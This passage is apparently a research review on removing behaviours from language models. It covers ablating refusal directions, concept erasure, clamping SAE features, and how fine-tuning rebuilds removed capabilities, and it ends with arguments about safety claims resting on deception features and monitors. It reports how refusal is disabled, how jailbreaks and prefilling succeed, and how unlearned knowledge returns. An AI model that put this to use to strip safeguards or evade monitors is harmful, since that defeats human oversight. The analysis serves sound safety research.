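Within the Qwen3 family, the effect of removing one direction clearly falls with size, though even in the 4-billion-parameter model it only about half disabled refusal. At 8 billion parameters, removing more directions had a large additional effect. Removing up to ten random directions did not change the refusal rates of the two largest models, so general damage does not explain the difference. General damage may explain part of the result for the smallest model, where removing random directions raised the rate of harmful answers from 22% to 45%.

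The 14-billion-parameter model still gave harmful answers to only 19% of requests after five directions were removed. This shows that removing one estimated direction was not enough, but it doesn't show that refusal depends on a small set of directions. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also dropped after the removals, and Winninger could not explain why.

It is also unclear whether the additional directions in Qwen3-8B are refusal directions in the usual sense. The first direction induced refusal when Winninger added it to harmless requests. The second did so for some sentences but soon led to nonsense, and the third, fourth and fifth had little or no effect. Removing all but the first direction was much less effective. These results look more like one main signal with weaker contributions than five interchangeable signals.

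### Model, size and estimate

Both studies removed the difference-in-means direction, so their results for it can be compared. Removing it led to harmful answers on 92% of requests in Llama3-8B but only 7% in Qwen3-8B, though the two models are about the same size. Size alone therefore cannot explain the disagreement, and the boundary at 8 billion parameters is based on only two models from one family.

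Reasoning may be part of the explanation. Qwen2.5-7B comes from the same developer as Qwen3-8B and is only slightly smaller, but it does not reason at length before answering. After the same removal, it gave harmful answers to 65% of requests, close to the figures for Llama2-7B and Gemma2-9B. A long chain of reasoning could give a model more chances to recognise that a request is harmful. Coalson and Hong tested no reasoning models and acknowledge that such models may refuse in a different, non-linear way. But the smallest Qwen3 also reasons, and removing one direction disabled most of its refusals. Qwen3-8B also differs from Qwen2.5-7B in the rest of its training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

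A poor estimate of the direction could be another cause. In Qwen3-8B, none of the four methods found a single direction that removed much refusal, which makes it less likely that Winninger simply chose a poor method. But even a good method can yield a poor direction from unsuitable prompts. Joad and colleagues estimated two directions for Gemma 2 9B from different selections of 32 harmful prompts in the same dataset. Removing one turned 1.8% of refusals into non-refusals, and removing the other turned 76%. In Qwen-7B-Chat, that share ranged from 17% to 64% across five random samples chosen by the same rule.

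This sensitivity also affects Joad and colleagues' argument for a shared refusal core. They report in their summary that a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 70 to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. In their detailed results, those figures come from other selections of prompts, and the mixed directions removed only 35 to 46% on average. That is still more than most single-category directions removed, but it is much weaker support for one component common to all refusals.

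The two studies also differed in how they intervened and how they judged answers. Coalson and Hong removed the direction from the activations at every layer, while Winninger edited the weights of selected layers. If the unedited layers can write along the same direction, they could restore some of the signal. Winninger names measurement as the main weakness of the study, since changing an automatic judge's instructions can change its scores.

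A failed removal is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one. Removing one direction from Llama3-8B leads it to give harmful answers to 92% of requests, so the model has no backup that can preserve refusal in most of those cases. Qwen3-8B changes little when one direction is removed, but this may be because it has redundant signals or because the estimated direction missed the one that matters. Using the same estimation method, intervention and judge on both models would show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

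## What remains after a feature is erased or clamped

Linear concept erasure largely avoids the risk of removing the wrong direction. It provably removes the information about a concept that a linear classifier could use at one place in the network. A linear classifier decides from a weighted sum of an activation's entries. But the later layers still receive the altered activation, and they can use information in it that a linear classifier can't.

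### What linear erasure guarantees

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced an early method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project out the directions that the classifier uses, so that it has nothing left to work with.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and repeat until none does better than always guessing the most common answer.

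One round of erasure is rarely enough, because other directions also partly separate the classes. Ravfogel and colleagues applied the method to word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They chose words with a strong male or female association, measured by how far each vector extended along the direction from "she" to "he". Although they used a single direction to pick the words, they found gender information spread over dozens to hundreds of directions.

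Before the erasure, a linear classifier separated the male-associated words from the female-associated ones perfectly. After 35 rounds of erasure, its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than chance, but a small neural network with one hidden layer still classified 85.0% of the words correctly.

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that linear erasure succeeds exactly when the average activation is the same for every class. Success means that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss (the penalty that training minimises) than a constant guess. The result holds for any convex loss function, including cross-entropy, the usual choice.

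The "if" part holds because, with a convex loss, a linear classifier can't do better on the real activations than it would if every activation were replaced by the average of its class. If these averages are all equal, the replacement gives the classifier the same input every time, so it can only guess.

LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. With *μ* for the overall average,

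*h*′ = *h* − *W*⁺*PW*(*h* − *μ*)

Here *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, *P* picks out the part in which the class averages differ, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that this part is at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept, so a single step is enough. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on) from one layer of the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Iterative projection removed 360 and still left some of the information.

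Removing too much also makes the results hard to interpret. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the methods on three properties. For two of them, random projections did more damage than iterative projection, so the damage from iterative projection could not be attributed to the missing concept. This did not happen with LEACE.

Projecting out the difference in means, as in the refusal experiments, also meets the condition. The averages for harmful and harmless requests differ by exactly that vector, so the projection makes them equal. But this holds only at the layer and token position where researchers estimated the direction. They usually remove the same direction at every other layer too, where the averages may differ along other directions.

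The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender might be unrecoverable across a whole set of biographies but still recoverable among those of nurses. Similarly, harmful and harmless requests could have equal averages overall while harmful and harmless requests about chemistry remain easy to tell apart.

### What a nonlinear reader can still find

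Suppose an activation has only two entries, *x* and *y*, and takes four values equally often:

| Activation (*x*, *y*) | Concept | *x* + *y* | Size of *x* + *y*, ignoring its sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Present | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | Present | −2 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | Absent | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | Absent | 0 | 0 |

The average is (0, 0) whether the concept is present or absent, so Belrose and colleagues' condition holds and LEACE would change nothing. But the last column still identifies the concept perfectly, and an MLP layer can compute that column with only two neurons, one that outputs *x* + *y* when the sum is positive and another that outputs −(*x* + *y*) when it is negative. Every transformer layer contains an MLP, so the next layer could recover the concept.

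In this example, whether a linear rule beats a constant guess depends on how performance is measured. The rule "present if *x* + *y* is above 1" gets three of the four cases right, while a constant guess gets two. This does not contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the related point that a linear score can still help rank members of one group above members of the other, even when the groups have equal averages. A later neuron that responds only above a threshold could therefore pick up part of a concept that has been erased in the linear sense.

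Methods that erase nonlinear information exist, but they lack an equally general guarantee. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without doing damage, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activation could contain the concept in encrypted form. According to *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), nonlinear classifiers can still recover concepts after earlier nonlinear erasure methods have been applied.

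*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a choice between linear erasure, which is provable but incomplete, and nonlinear methods, which erase more in practice but often leave it unclear whether the concept is gone or only harder to find. The paper offers a nonlinear method with a proof, but the proof depends on conditions about the whole population of data, and a developer could only estimate those conditions from samples.

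### How later layers recover an erased concept

The two main ways a later layer can restore a concept are to compute it from a correlated property and to copy it from another token position. Suppose a developer erases whether a noun is singular or plural from the activations for "These keys". The activation at "keys" may still identify the word, and a later MLP layer can use that to compute that the noun is plural. If the developer erased the information only at "keys", an attention head can also copy it from "These".

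In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) measured such recovery in BERT. They erased part-of-speech information from one layer by iterative projection, ran the rest of the network, and trained new classifiers to find the information in later layers. The new classifiers were only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points less accurate than usual when the information was erased in one of the first seven layers, but 16.6 to 46.4 points less accurate when it was erased in a later one.

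Recovery was much weaker when the word itself was hidden and the model had to infer the part of speech from the surrounding words. After erasure at the second layer, accuracy in later layers reached only 32.7 to 42.1%. Recovery seems to depend on what else the input contains. The experiment doesn't show whether the network computed the concept again or the concept survived in nonlinear form and later became linear again, but the result is the same for someone who wants to block a behaviour.

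Recovery also makes it hard to tell which layer matters most. Belrose and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with LEACE, erasing part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. The model's word predictions worsened little until layer 8 and most at layer 11. They conclude that the concept has its causal effect mainly around layer 11. But layer 11 is near the end of this 12-layer model, so few layers remain to repair the loss. Erasing the concept earlier might have little effect because the network recovers, even if early layers use the concept too.

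Belrose and colleagues erase the concept at every layer to keep later layers from recovering it, a method they call concept scrubbing. They fit an eraser for the first layer, apply it, and run the altered activations through to the next layer before fitting the next eraser. Each erasure changes what later layers compute, so if they fitted every eraser to the intact model and then applied them all together, the later ones might remove the wrong directions.

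One study scrubbed part-of-speech information from several language models and measured how well the models still predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better).

| Model | Intact | Random directions erased | Part of speech erased with LEACE | Guessing from token frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
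| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Removing the same number of random directions did little harm, so these models clearly depend on the erased information. But the scrubbed Pythia-12B predicted text worse than a method that ignores context. Losing the distinction between nouns and verbs is unlikely to explain all of this damage. The erasers probably damaged other information too, or put the network in states that never occurred in training. An older erasure method did even more harm, raising the figure for LLaMA-7B to 3.24.

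Part of speech is relevant to almost every word, so removing it was bound to hurt the model's performance. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts, which would be closer to what a safety developer wants to remove. Scrubbing also acts only on the input to each layer, so the layer can still compute the concept from nonlinear traces and use it before the next eraser acts.

### The part that a clamp leaves alone

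Clamping an SAE feature removes less than linear erasure does, because the usual clamp leaves the other dictionary items and the reconstruction residual unchanged. The residual may contain part of the concept that developers want to remove, but dropping it would also remove everything else that the SAE fails to reproduce.

Suppose later layers detect harmful requests by how far the activation extends along some direction, and treat anything above 0.8 as harmful. For one request the total is 3.0, of which the feature labelled "harmful request" supplies 2.0, other features 0.4 and the residual 0.6. Clamping the labelled feature to zero leaves 1.0, so later layers still treat the request as harmful even though the clamp worked as intended.

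In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that much of the residual is systematic, so it can't be dismissed as random noise. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the residual vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger SAEs mostly had trouble with the same passages as smaller ones, so a larger dictionary may not solve the problem. These measurements show that the residual has enough structure to contain a concept, but not that it contains any particular one.

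In theory, clamping a feature to zero can leave part of it in the model. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives that an SAE can underestimate a feature's strength when the feature overlaps with others, and can miss the feature altogether when the overlap is severe. If an SAE assigns a feature a strength of 2 when the true strength is 3, clamping it to zero subtracts only 2 and leaves 1.

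A related method for editing token embeddings, the vectors a model starts with, seems to have a similar problem. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) splits each embedding into feature contributions plus an error term, then subtracts the contributions related to a concept. Subtracting more than the measured amount often erased the concept better, possibly because the measured contributions were too small, though subtracting extra could also work by pushing the embedding past neutral for that concept.

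An SAE can reconstruct data accurately without learning the features that underlie it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial data with 3,200 known features. Three types missed most of the features despite reconstructing the data well, and one of them closely matched only 3. The fourth type recovered 99.9% in this simple setting but 43% in a harder one, where the others recovered 7 to 9%. In the harder setting, the SAEs found almost exclusively the most common features, so they would presumably miss a feature for a rare harmful behaviour.

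*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs trained at the same place in Gemma-3 1B. Their reconstruction error was almost unrelated to two measures of error in predicting how combinations of features affect behaviour, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.03. A low reconstruction error is therefore not evidence that a clamp covers the whole behaviour.

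In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) report that they restored suppressed behaviour, mostly through the reconstruction residual, while the clamped features stayed close to their set values.

### Routes that an intervention creates

Intervening on activations can also mislead in the opposite way, by opening a route that the model never uses on ordinary inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrated this for patching along a direction, in which researchers replace an activation's value along that direction with its value on another input. If the output changes accordingly, they usually infer that the direction carries the information in question.

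The paper's toy network takes a number *x* and computes three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*). It then multiplies these by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so the output is *x*. The first hidden unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third passes the input through to the output.

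| Run | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, third unit patched from input 5 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 along an equal mix of the first two units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the patch spreads the disconnected unit's difference of 4 equally over the first two units. This raises the dormant unit from 0 to 2, which adds 4 to the output. Someone who looked only at the outputs would think this mixed direction stores the input, although the network normally sends nothing along it.

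Real networks contain many directions that could form such a mixture. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activity are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues studied one such layer, which earlier work had found contributes little to the IOI task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended.

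Patching along the trained direction reduced the margin for the right name by 46.7%. Without the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction was only 13.5%, and patching all the neurons in the layer slightly increased the margin. An effective direction still existed after the layer's weights were replaced with random numbers. In contrast, a direction trained in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect without the part that the name-mover heads do not read.

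Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. They applied it to the third unit of the toy network, which does carry the signal. Part of that unit's direction counts as disconnected, because some combinations of changes to the second and third units cancel out. Without that part, patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

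This figure assumes that the remaining part of the direction keeps its reduced length. Rescaling that part to length 1, as is usual for patching, returns the output to 5. But the mixed direction then passes the test too, because only one direction in the toy network affects the output. The test therefore can't distinguish a real signal from a dormant one in this network, which supports a weaker version of the objection. The test is more informative for an MLP layer, where hundreds of directions affect the output.

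Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The patch made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that shifting about half the margin is substantial for one component, since several usually contribute to the same signal. For their factual recall experiments, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues expect such directions to fail on other facts.

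The two sides also disagree about whether to call these routes illusions. Wu and colleagues consider them facts about how networks work. Which view is more useful depends on the purpose. A route that GPT-2 doesn't normally use would mislead a researcher who wants to know how it picks a name. But a developer who wants to rule out a behaviour has to consider every route that the weights allow, including unused ones.

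Later work suggests that searches readily find such routes where they exist. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call them hidden pathways, meaning parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs but affect behaviour under an intervention. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters, so that they knew which interventions relied on them. On all the test prompts, the pathways stayed inactive and did not change the models' answers.

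Liu and Chen used distributed alignment search to train directions on a task about choosing "he" or "she". When the planted pathways worked by driving individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of the successful patches got most of their effect through those pathways. Measuring the distance between patched and ordinary activations did not expose the problem. On this task, by two common measures, patches that worked through planted pathways were, if anything, closer to ordinary activations than the other patches were.

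In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on one task, subject-verb agreement, when Liu and Chen kept the search away from the directions that normally carry the answer. These figures may miss some cases because Liu and Chen's method is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range but their combination is unusual.

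### What a restored behaviour proves

If a suppressed behaviour returns while a feature stays clamped, the feature is not a complete bottleneck for that behaviour. A single case is enough to show this, even if the model never uses the alternative route on ordinary inputs.

But restoring a behaviour by changing an activation partway through the network shows only that later layers can produce the behaviour from an activation in which the feature is clamped. Earlier layers might never write such an activation in response to a prompt. In the extreme case, someone could write the answer into the residual stream just before the output, and the behaviour would return no matter which feature was clamped. The less researchers have to supply, the more a restoration shows about what the model could do on its own.

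In Munigety's experiment, GPT-2 small still chose the right names after fifteen name features were ablated, without any intervention to restore the behaviour. A clamped chat model could fall anywhere between these cases. Its users usually can't edit activations, but they can choose their prompts, and some of the jailbreaks that Coalson and Hong tested changed activations greatly. Restoring a behaviour by intervention doesn't show whether a prompt could do the same.

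## How further training rebuilds a removed behaviour

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the weights stayed fixed after the removal. Components later in the network compensated within a single run and went back to normal once the experimenter stopped intervening. Further training changes the weights, so a removed behaviour can come back in parts of the network that had no role in it before, and it stays there.

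Many models receive more training after a safety test. Developers update them, customers fine-tune them (train them further on a smaller set of examples), and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. A claim about such a model has to hold under both kinds of compensation, because a feature that is a complete bottleneck when tested could stop being one after fine-tuning.

Each training step computes a gradient, which estimates how a small change to each weight would change the model's error. The step then adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. If a behaviour would reduce error on the training examples but the part that used to produce it is gone, the updates strengthen whatever other parts can help produce it.

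### Concepts that returned after pruning

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, observed this in small language models, including DistilBERT (66 million parameters) and DistilGPT2 (82 million). They first trained each model to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. Then they ranked all the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words. They set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the damaged model on the same task.

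DistilBERT's F1 score, which combines how many names the model finds with how many of its labels are right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data. The concept had also moved between layers. Layer 6, the last one, originally had the largest share (22%) of the neurons that respond strongly to place names, but after retraining it had 9% and layer 4 had the most, with 20%. The neurons that came to represent the concept had often responded to something related before. One had been most active on words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian", and after retraining its top words also included "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

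Recovery within two passes through the training data is less remarkable given that Lo and colleagues had trained the intact models on this task for only three. The pruning was also too crude to isolate a concept. In DistilGPT2, removing the half of the neurons that respond most to place names lowered the F1 score from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The study shows that a model can move a concept to other neurons when training requires it, but finding out whether any of the concept had survived the pruning would require comparing the pruned model with one that never learned the concept.

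### Unlearned knowledge and brief retraining

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared removing knowledge of biology after training with leaving it out of the training data. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. They trained one model on every article, then applied Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a finished model to corrupt its internal representations of a chosen subject. They trained another without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then fine-tuned both models on an equal mixture of biology and other text until each predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model.

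The filtered model, which had never trained on biology articles, needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens of biology text. That is roughly two thirds of the about 137 million biology tokens in the original training text. The unlearned model needed 50 steps, or 13 million tokens, roughly a tenth of the original amount. Much of the biology had evidently stayed in its weights in some form.

Far less text than thirteen million tokens, which is about a hundred novels, can undo most of the effect. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) applied RMU to a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, to remove its ability to predict stories about forests and trees. Retraining on 64 such stories reversed most of the unlearning. The retraining may not have to cover the removed subject. Shilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless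 tasks brought back suppressed information, so a customer who fine-tunes a model could reverse a removal without intending to.

Both measurements cover one unlearning method, applied to small models. They also track how well a model predicts text, which is only a rough guide to what someone could do with the model's help.

### How training can hide a feature

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, examined how training against an output can leave the underlying feature in place. Their toy network receives 16 numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. An encoder compresses them into four hidden numbers, and a decoder tries to reconstruct all 16. For a feature B, the decoder computes

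output = score + bias, or 0 if that sum is negative

The score is a weighted sum of the hidden numbers. The output is the score plus a constant, the bias, or 0 if that total is negative. Suppose the score is 0.5 when B is present and 0 when it is absent. With a bias of −0.1, the outputs are 0.4 and 0. If training lowers the bias to −0.6, both outputs are 0, although the scores still differ.

Samanta and colleagues first trained networks to reconstruct their inputs, then trained them to keep the output for B close to zero while still reconstructing the rest. In 100 of these networks, they held the encoder fixed throughout. The suppressed output detected B about as well as guessing, with a ROC-AUC of 0.505 (guessing gives 0.5). Restoring only the bias to a value saved before the suppression raised the ROC-AUC to 0.815. The recovery was partial, since the restored output detected 35.5% of the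 inputs that contained B at a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

They also checked that the output had not simply increased for every input. In these networks, features A and B pointed in opposite directions along the same axis. An alternative repair that ignored the sign of the score also raised the output for B, but it raised the output for A alone even more. Its ROC-AUC was 0.159, far worse than guessing. Tests of whether a removed behaviour can return need the same kind of check, on inputs where the behaviour should be absent.

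When the suppression training could also alter the encoder, B's contribution to the hidden numbers shrank to about a hundredth of its former size, and restoring the bias no longer helped (0.501). Most of this shrinkage came from training on the other 15 outputs. Training on those outputs alone, with no penalty on B, shrank B almost as much, because B took up shared space and interfered with their reconstruction. B's encoder weights did not shrink when the team set B to zero in the inputs.

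Even then, some information about B remained. A linear classifier that read the hidden numbers did little better than guessing (0.511), but a more flexible one based on decision trees reached 0.722, compared with 0.931 before the suppression. A little noise reduced the tree-based classifier's score to 0.502, so the remaining information was faint.

Training against an output can therefore either hide a feature while leaving it almost intact or degrade it, depending on which weights the training can change. Hiding would help explain why RMU can be reversed so quickly, since there would be little to rebuild. But Samanta and colleagues caution that their networks do not establish how unlearning works in language models. Their repair also needed a saved copy of the old bias, which an outsider would not normally have.

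### Rebuilding refusal on purpose

Coalson and Hong use the same tendency to protect a safeguard. They had found that removing one direction was enough to disable much of the refusal in four chat models, so they designed a training loop that makes a model learn to refuse in other ways:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove it, together with all the directions from earlier rounds, at every layer and token position while the model processes harmful requests.
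3. Train the model to refuse those requests anyway. On harmless requests, remove nothing and train the model to answer as the original did.
4. Repeat with the newly trained model.

The removal in step 2 extends the projection used for a single direction:

*h*′ = *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*

The columns of *Q* are directions of length 1, at right angles to each other, that together span all the directions found so far. The loop ran for ten rounds of about 10,000 examples each. The harmless examples included 200 requests that only sound harmful, since a model could otherwise learn to refuse any request containing certain words.

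Coalson and Hong tested five models with six types of jailbreak. On average, the attacks produced harmful answers 28.4% of the time before the training and 1.6% afterwards.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Harmless requests that sound harmful, answered before | Answered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama3-8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
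| Gemma2-2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

The trained models answered 88.5% of harmless requests, down from about 95%. This figure weights ordinary requests and those that sound harmful equally. Nearly all of the drop came from the second group, which had only 50 requests in the test. Another defence, which trains a model to withstand disturbances of its activations, allowed 2.1% of attacks to succeed. The difference in attack success between the two defences could be due to chance (*p* = 0.051), but models trained with the other defence answered only 77.6% of the harmless requests.

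Some attacks still worked. One of the six, which scrambles the word order of the request, succeeded against Gemma2-9B 21.5% of the time. In a separate test, the attacker wrote the first few words of the model's answer to make it sound willing, and the trained Llama3-8B gave harmful answers to more than 80% of requests.

The evidence for independent routes comes mainly from Llama3-8B. Removing all ten directions from the trained model raised harmful answers only from 0 to 1%. The version of Llama3-8B discussed earlier lost nearly all of its refusals in the same test, but it had been trained with only the latest direction removed in each round. Five of the ten directions from the full method could also cause refusal when added to harmless requests. The jailbreaks suppressed the directions to different degrees, with two attacks weakening the first two directions by more than half but the next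 three by only 25 to 45%.

This is good evidence that refusal no longer depends on the directions found during training, but weaker evidence that the ten directions back each other up. When a model still refuses with all ten removed, something outside them must be responsible. Directions six to ten were also barely active on any of the prompts, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds produced nonlinear mechanisms that their method cannot detect.

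The models had also been trained to refuse under this kind of removal, so a fairer test removes a direction that was not used in training. Coalson and Hong applied the two standard methods for finding a refusal direction to four of the trained models. Removing the difference-in-means direction led to harmful answers on at most 1.5% of requests. Removing an optimised direction led to harmful answers on at most 1.5% of requests in three of the models, but on 17% in Llama3-8B. That model apparently still has a partial weakness that ten rounds of training did not cover.

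Redundancy is useful in a safeguard, and developers can train for it. But the same experiment weakens claims that blocking a feature will block a behaviour. If a developer keeps a deception feature clamped during further training, and the training happens to reward some deceptive answers, the result is the fail-closed loop with deception in place of refusal. The updates would favour any route to deception that avoids the clamp. How quickly that would happen is unknown. The chat models could already refuse, and their training examples demonstrated refusal directly, so a behaviour that training rewards only occasionally might take much longer to rebuild.

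### Confining a capability to a known place

Relearning may be easy partly because researchers look for a capability only after training has spread it through the network. Cloud and colleagues propose choosing where the capability should go before training starts. Their method, gradient routing, runs the model as usual but blocks some weight updates, so that examples of the unwanted subject change only a designated part of the network. The developer deletes that part after training.

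Cloud and colleagues trained a model on children's stories, using a method called routing to direct what it learned from forest stories mainly into extra neurons. They then deleted those neurons and retrained the model on 64 forest stories. When every forest story was labelled, routing resisted this retraining only about as well as the unlearning method RMU, after correcting for the general damage that routing does. A model trained without the forest stories resisted it best.

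When some of the forest stories were unlabelled, routing resisted retraining better than every alternative, including filtering, though the model became somewhat worse at other stories. Cloud and colleagues attribute the resistance to what they call absorption. Training on the labelled stories builds useful units in the designated part of the network. These units also help to predict the unlabelled stories, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

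They also tried the method on virology in a model with 700 million parameters, routing 20 tokens such as "virus" and "RNA". Deleting the designated region raised the model's prediction loss by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on general text, so they had to repair the model with a little ordinary training. They then retrained it for up to 20 steps on two virology texts. The loss remained 0.182 above its original level on virology text and 0.032 above it on general text. The difference suggests that the deletion removed some knowledge specific to virology, but retraining on two texts is a very mild test.

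Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, for their experiment on biology. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. Biology articles could update only these parts. For some of the other articles, they switched off the reserved parts so the model learned to work without them. They trained the whole network on most articles as usual.

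After Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved parts, their model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to regain its knowledge of biology, the same as the model that had never seen biology articles and seven times as many as the RMU model. A model that is worse in general might also relearn slowly, so they compared theirs with filtered models whose training they had cut short to match its loss on general text. In the later stages of fine-tuning, their model recovered at about the same rate as a model that had missed only the biology articles. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5 to 6%.

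They also measured how much unlabelled material leaks into the rest of the network. They trained a model of 64 million parameters on English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove, and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though all of these are tiny by current standards.

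Removal can do little better than match a model that never saw the material, and such a model can still learn the subject from new text. Shilov and colleagues also expect that a user could supply the missing information in a prompt, which already works against models trained on filtered data. So for a model that others can retrain, claiming that restoring a capability would take a certain amount of data and computing is more realistic than claiming that the capability cannot return.

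In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add removable modules to a network and route subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics into them. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had nearly the same effect as leaving the subject out of training. They report that the removed capabilities were harder to recover by fine-tuning than capabilities removed by conventional unlearning.

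These studies remove knowledge, but a safety claim may concern a behaviour such as deception. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to reward hacking, where a model scores highly by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In small test environments, models in the configuration meant for deployment never hacked, even when training included 16 examples that allowed hacking for every one that did not. Penalising the hacking failed to eliminate it in five of these environments. The weights stayed fixed after the removal, so the result does not show how soon the hacking would return if training resumed without the routing.

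## What redundancy does to safety claims about one feature

People usually state a single-feature safety claim in one sentence, such as "The deception feature is off, so the model will not deceive anyone." This blocking claim needs three premises to be a full argument.

1. The clamp holds the feature at zero at every token whenever the model runs.
2. Holding the feature at zero stops the known route to deception.
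3. The deployed model has no other route to deception, on any input it will receive.
4. Therefore, the deployed model will not deceive anyone.

A developer can check premise 1 by logging the feature's value. A typical clamping experiment supports premise 2, because deception falls when the feature is set to zero. Neither tests premise 3. If the model has a second route to deception, premises 1 and 2 remain true but the conclusion is false, so repeating the experiment more carefully would not expose the error.

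Premise 3 holds only if the feature is a complete bottleneck, and there is little reason to presume it is. GPT-2 small kept choosing the right names without fifteen of its name features, and Cui and colleagues restored suppressed behaviour while the clamped features stayed close to their set values. Refusal in Llama3-8B comes closer to having a bottleneck, since removing one direction led to harmful answers on 92% of requests. But a clamp that stopped deception 92% of the time would not justify saying that the model cannot deceive.

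The monitoring claim has a similar gap:

1. The monitor reads the feature correctly at every token.
2. The feature stayed below the alarm threshold throughout the conversation.
3. No route produces deception while the feature is below the threshold.
4. Therefore, the model did not deceive anyone in this conversation.

Redundancy weakens this claim, but the monitor can still be useful. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 contains deception, and that the feature is active in 80% of such conversations. If false alarms are rare, the probability of deception falls from 0.1% to about 0.02% when the monitor doesn't flag a conversation. This reduction depends on the 80% figure, which is hard to measure. To measure it, the developer needs examples of deception found without using the feature. If the developer collected examples by looking for conversations in which the feature was active, the monitor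 would seem to miss nothing.

For a safeguard claim about refusal, the argument runs:

1. The refusal direction is intact in the deployed model.
2. Every harmful request that users make activates it strongly enough.
3. Whenever it is strongly active, the model refuses, and no other route leads to a harmful answer.
4. Therefore, the model will refuse harmful requests.

Redundancy can weaken or protect the conclusion. If a route to harmful answers bypasses refusal, premise 3 is false. But a second refusal signal can protect the conclusion when premise 2 is false, because the model may still refuse a request that does not activate the first signal. The second signal adds less protection the more often both signals fail on the same requests.

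### Zero failures in 1,000 prompts

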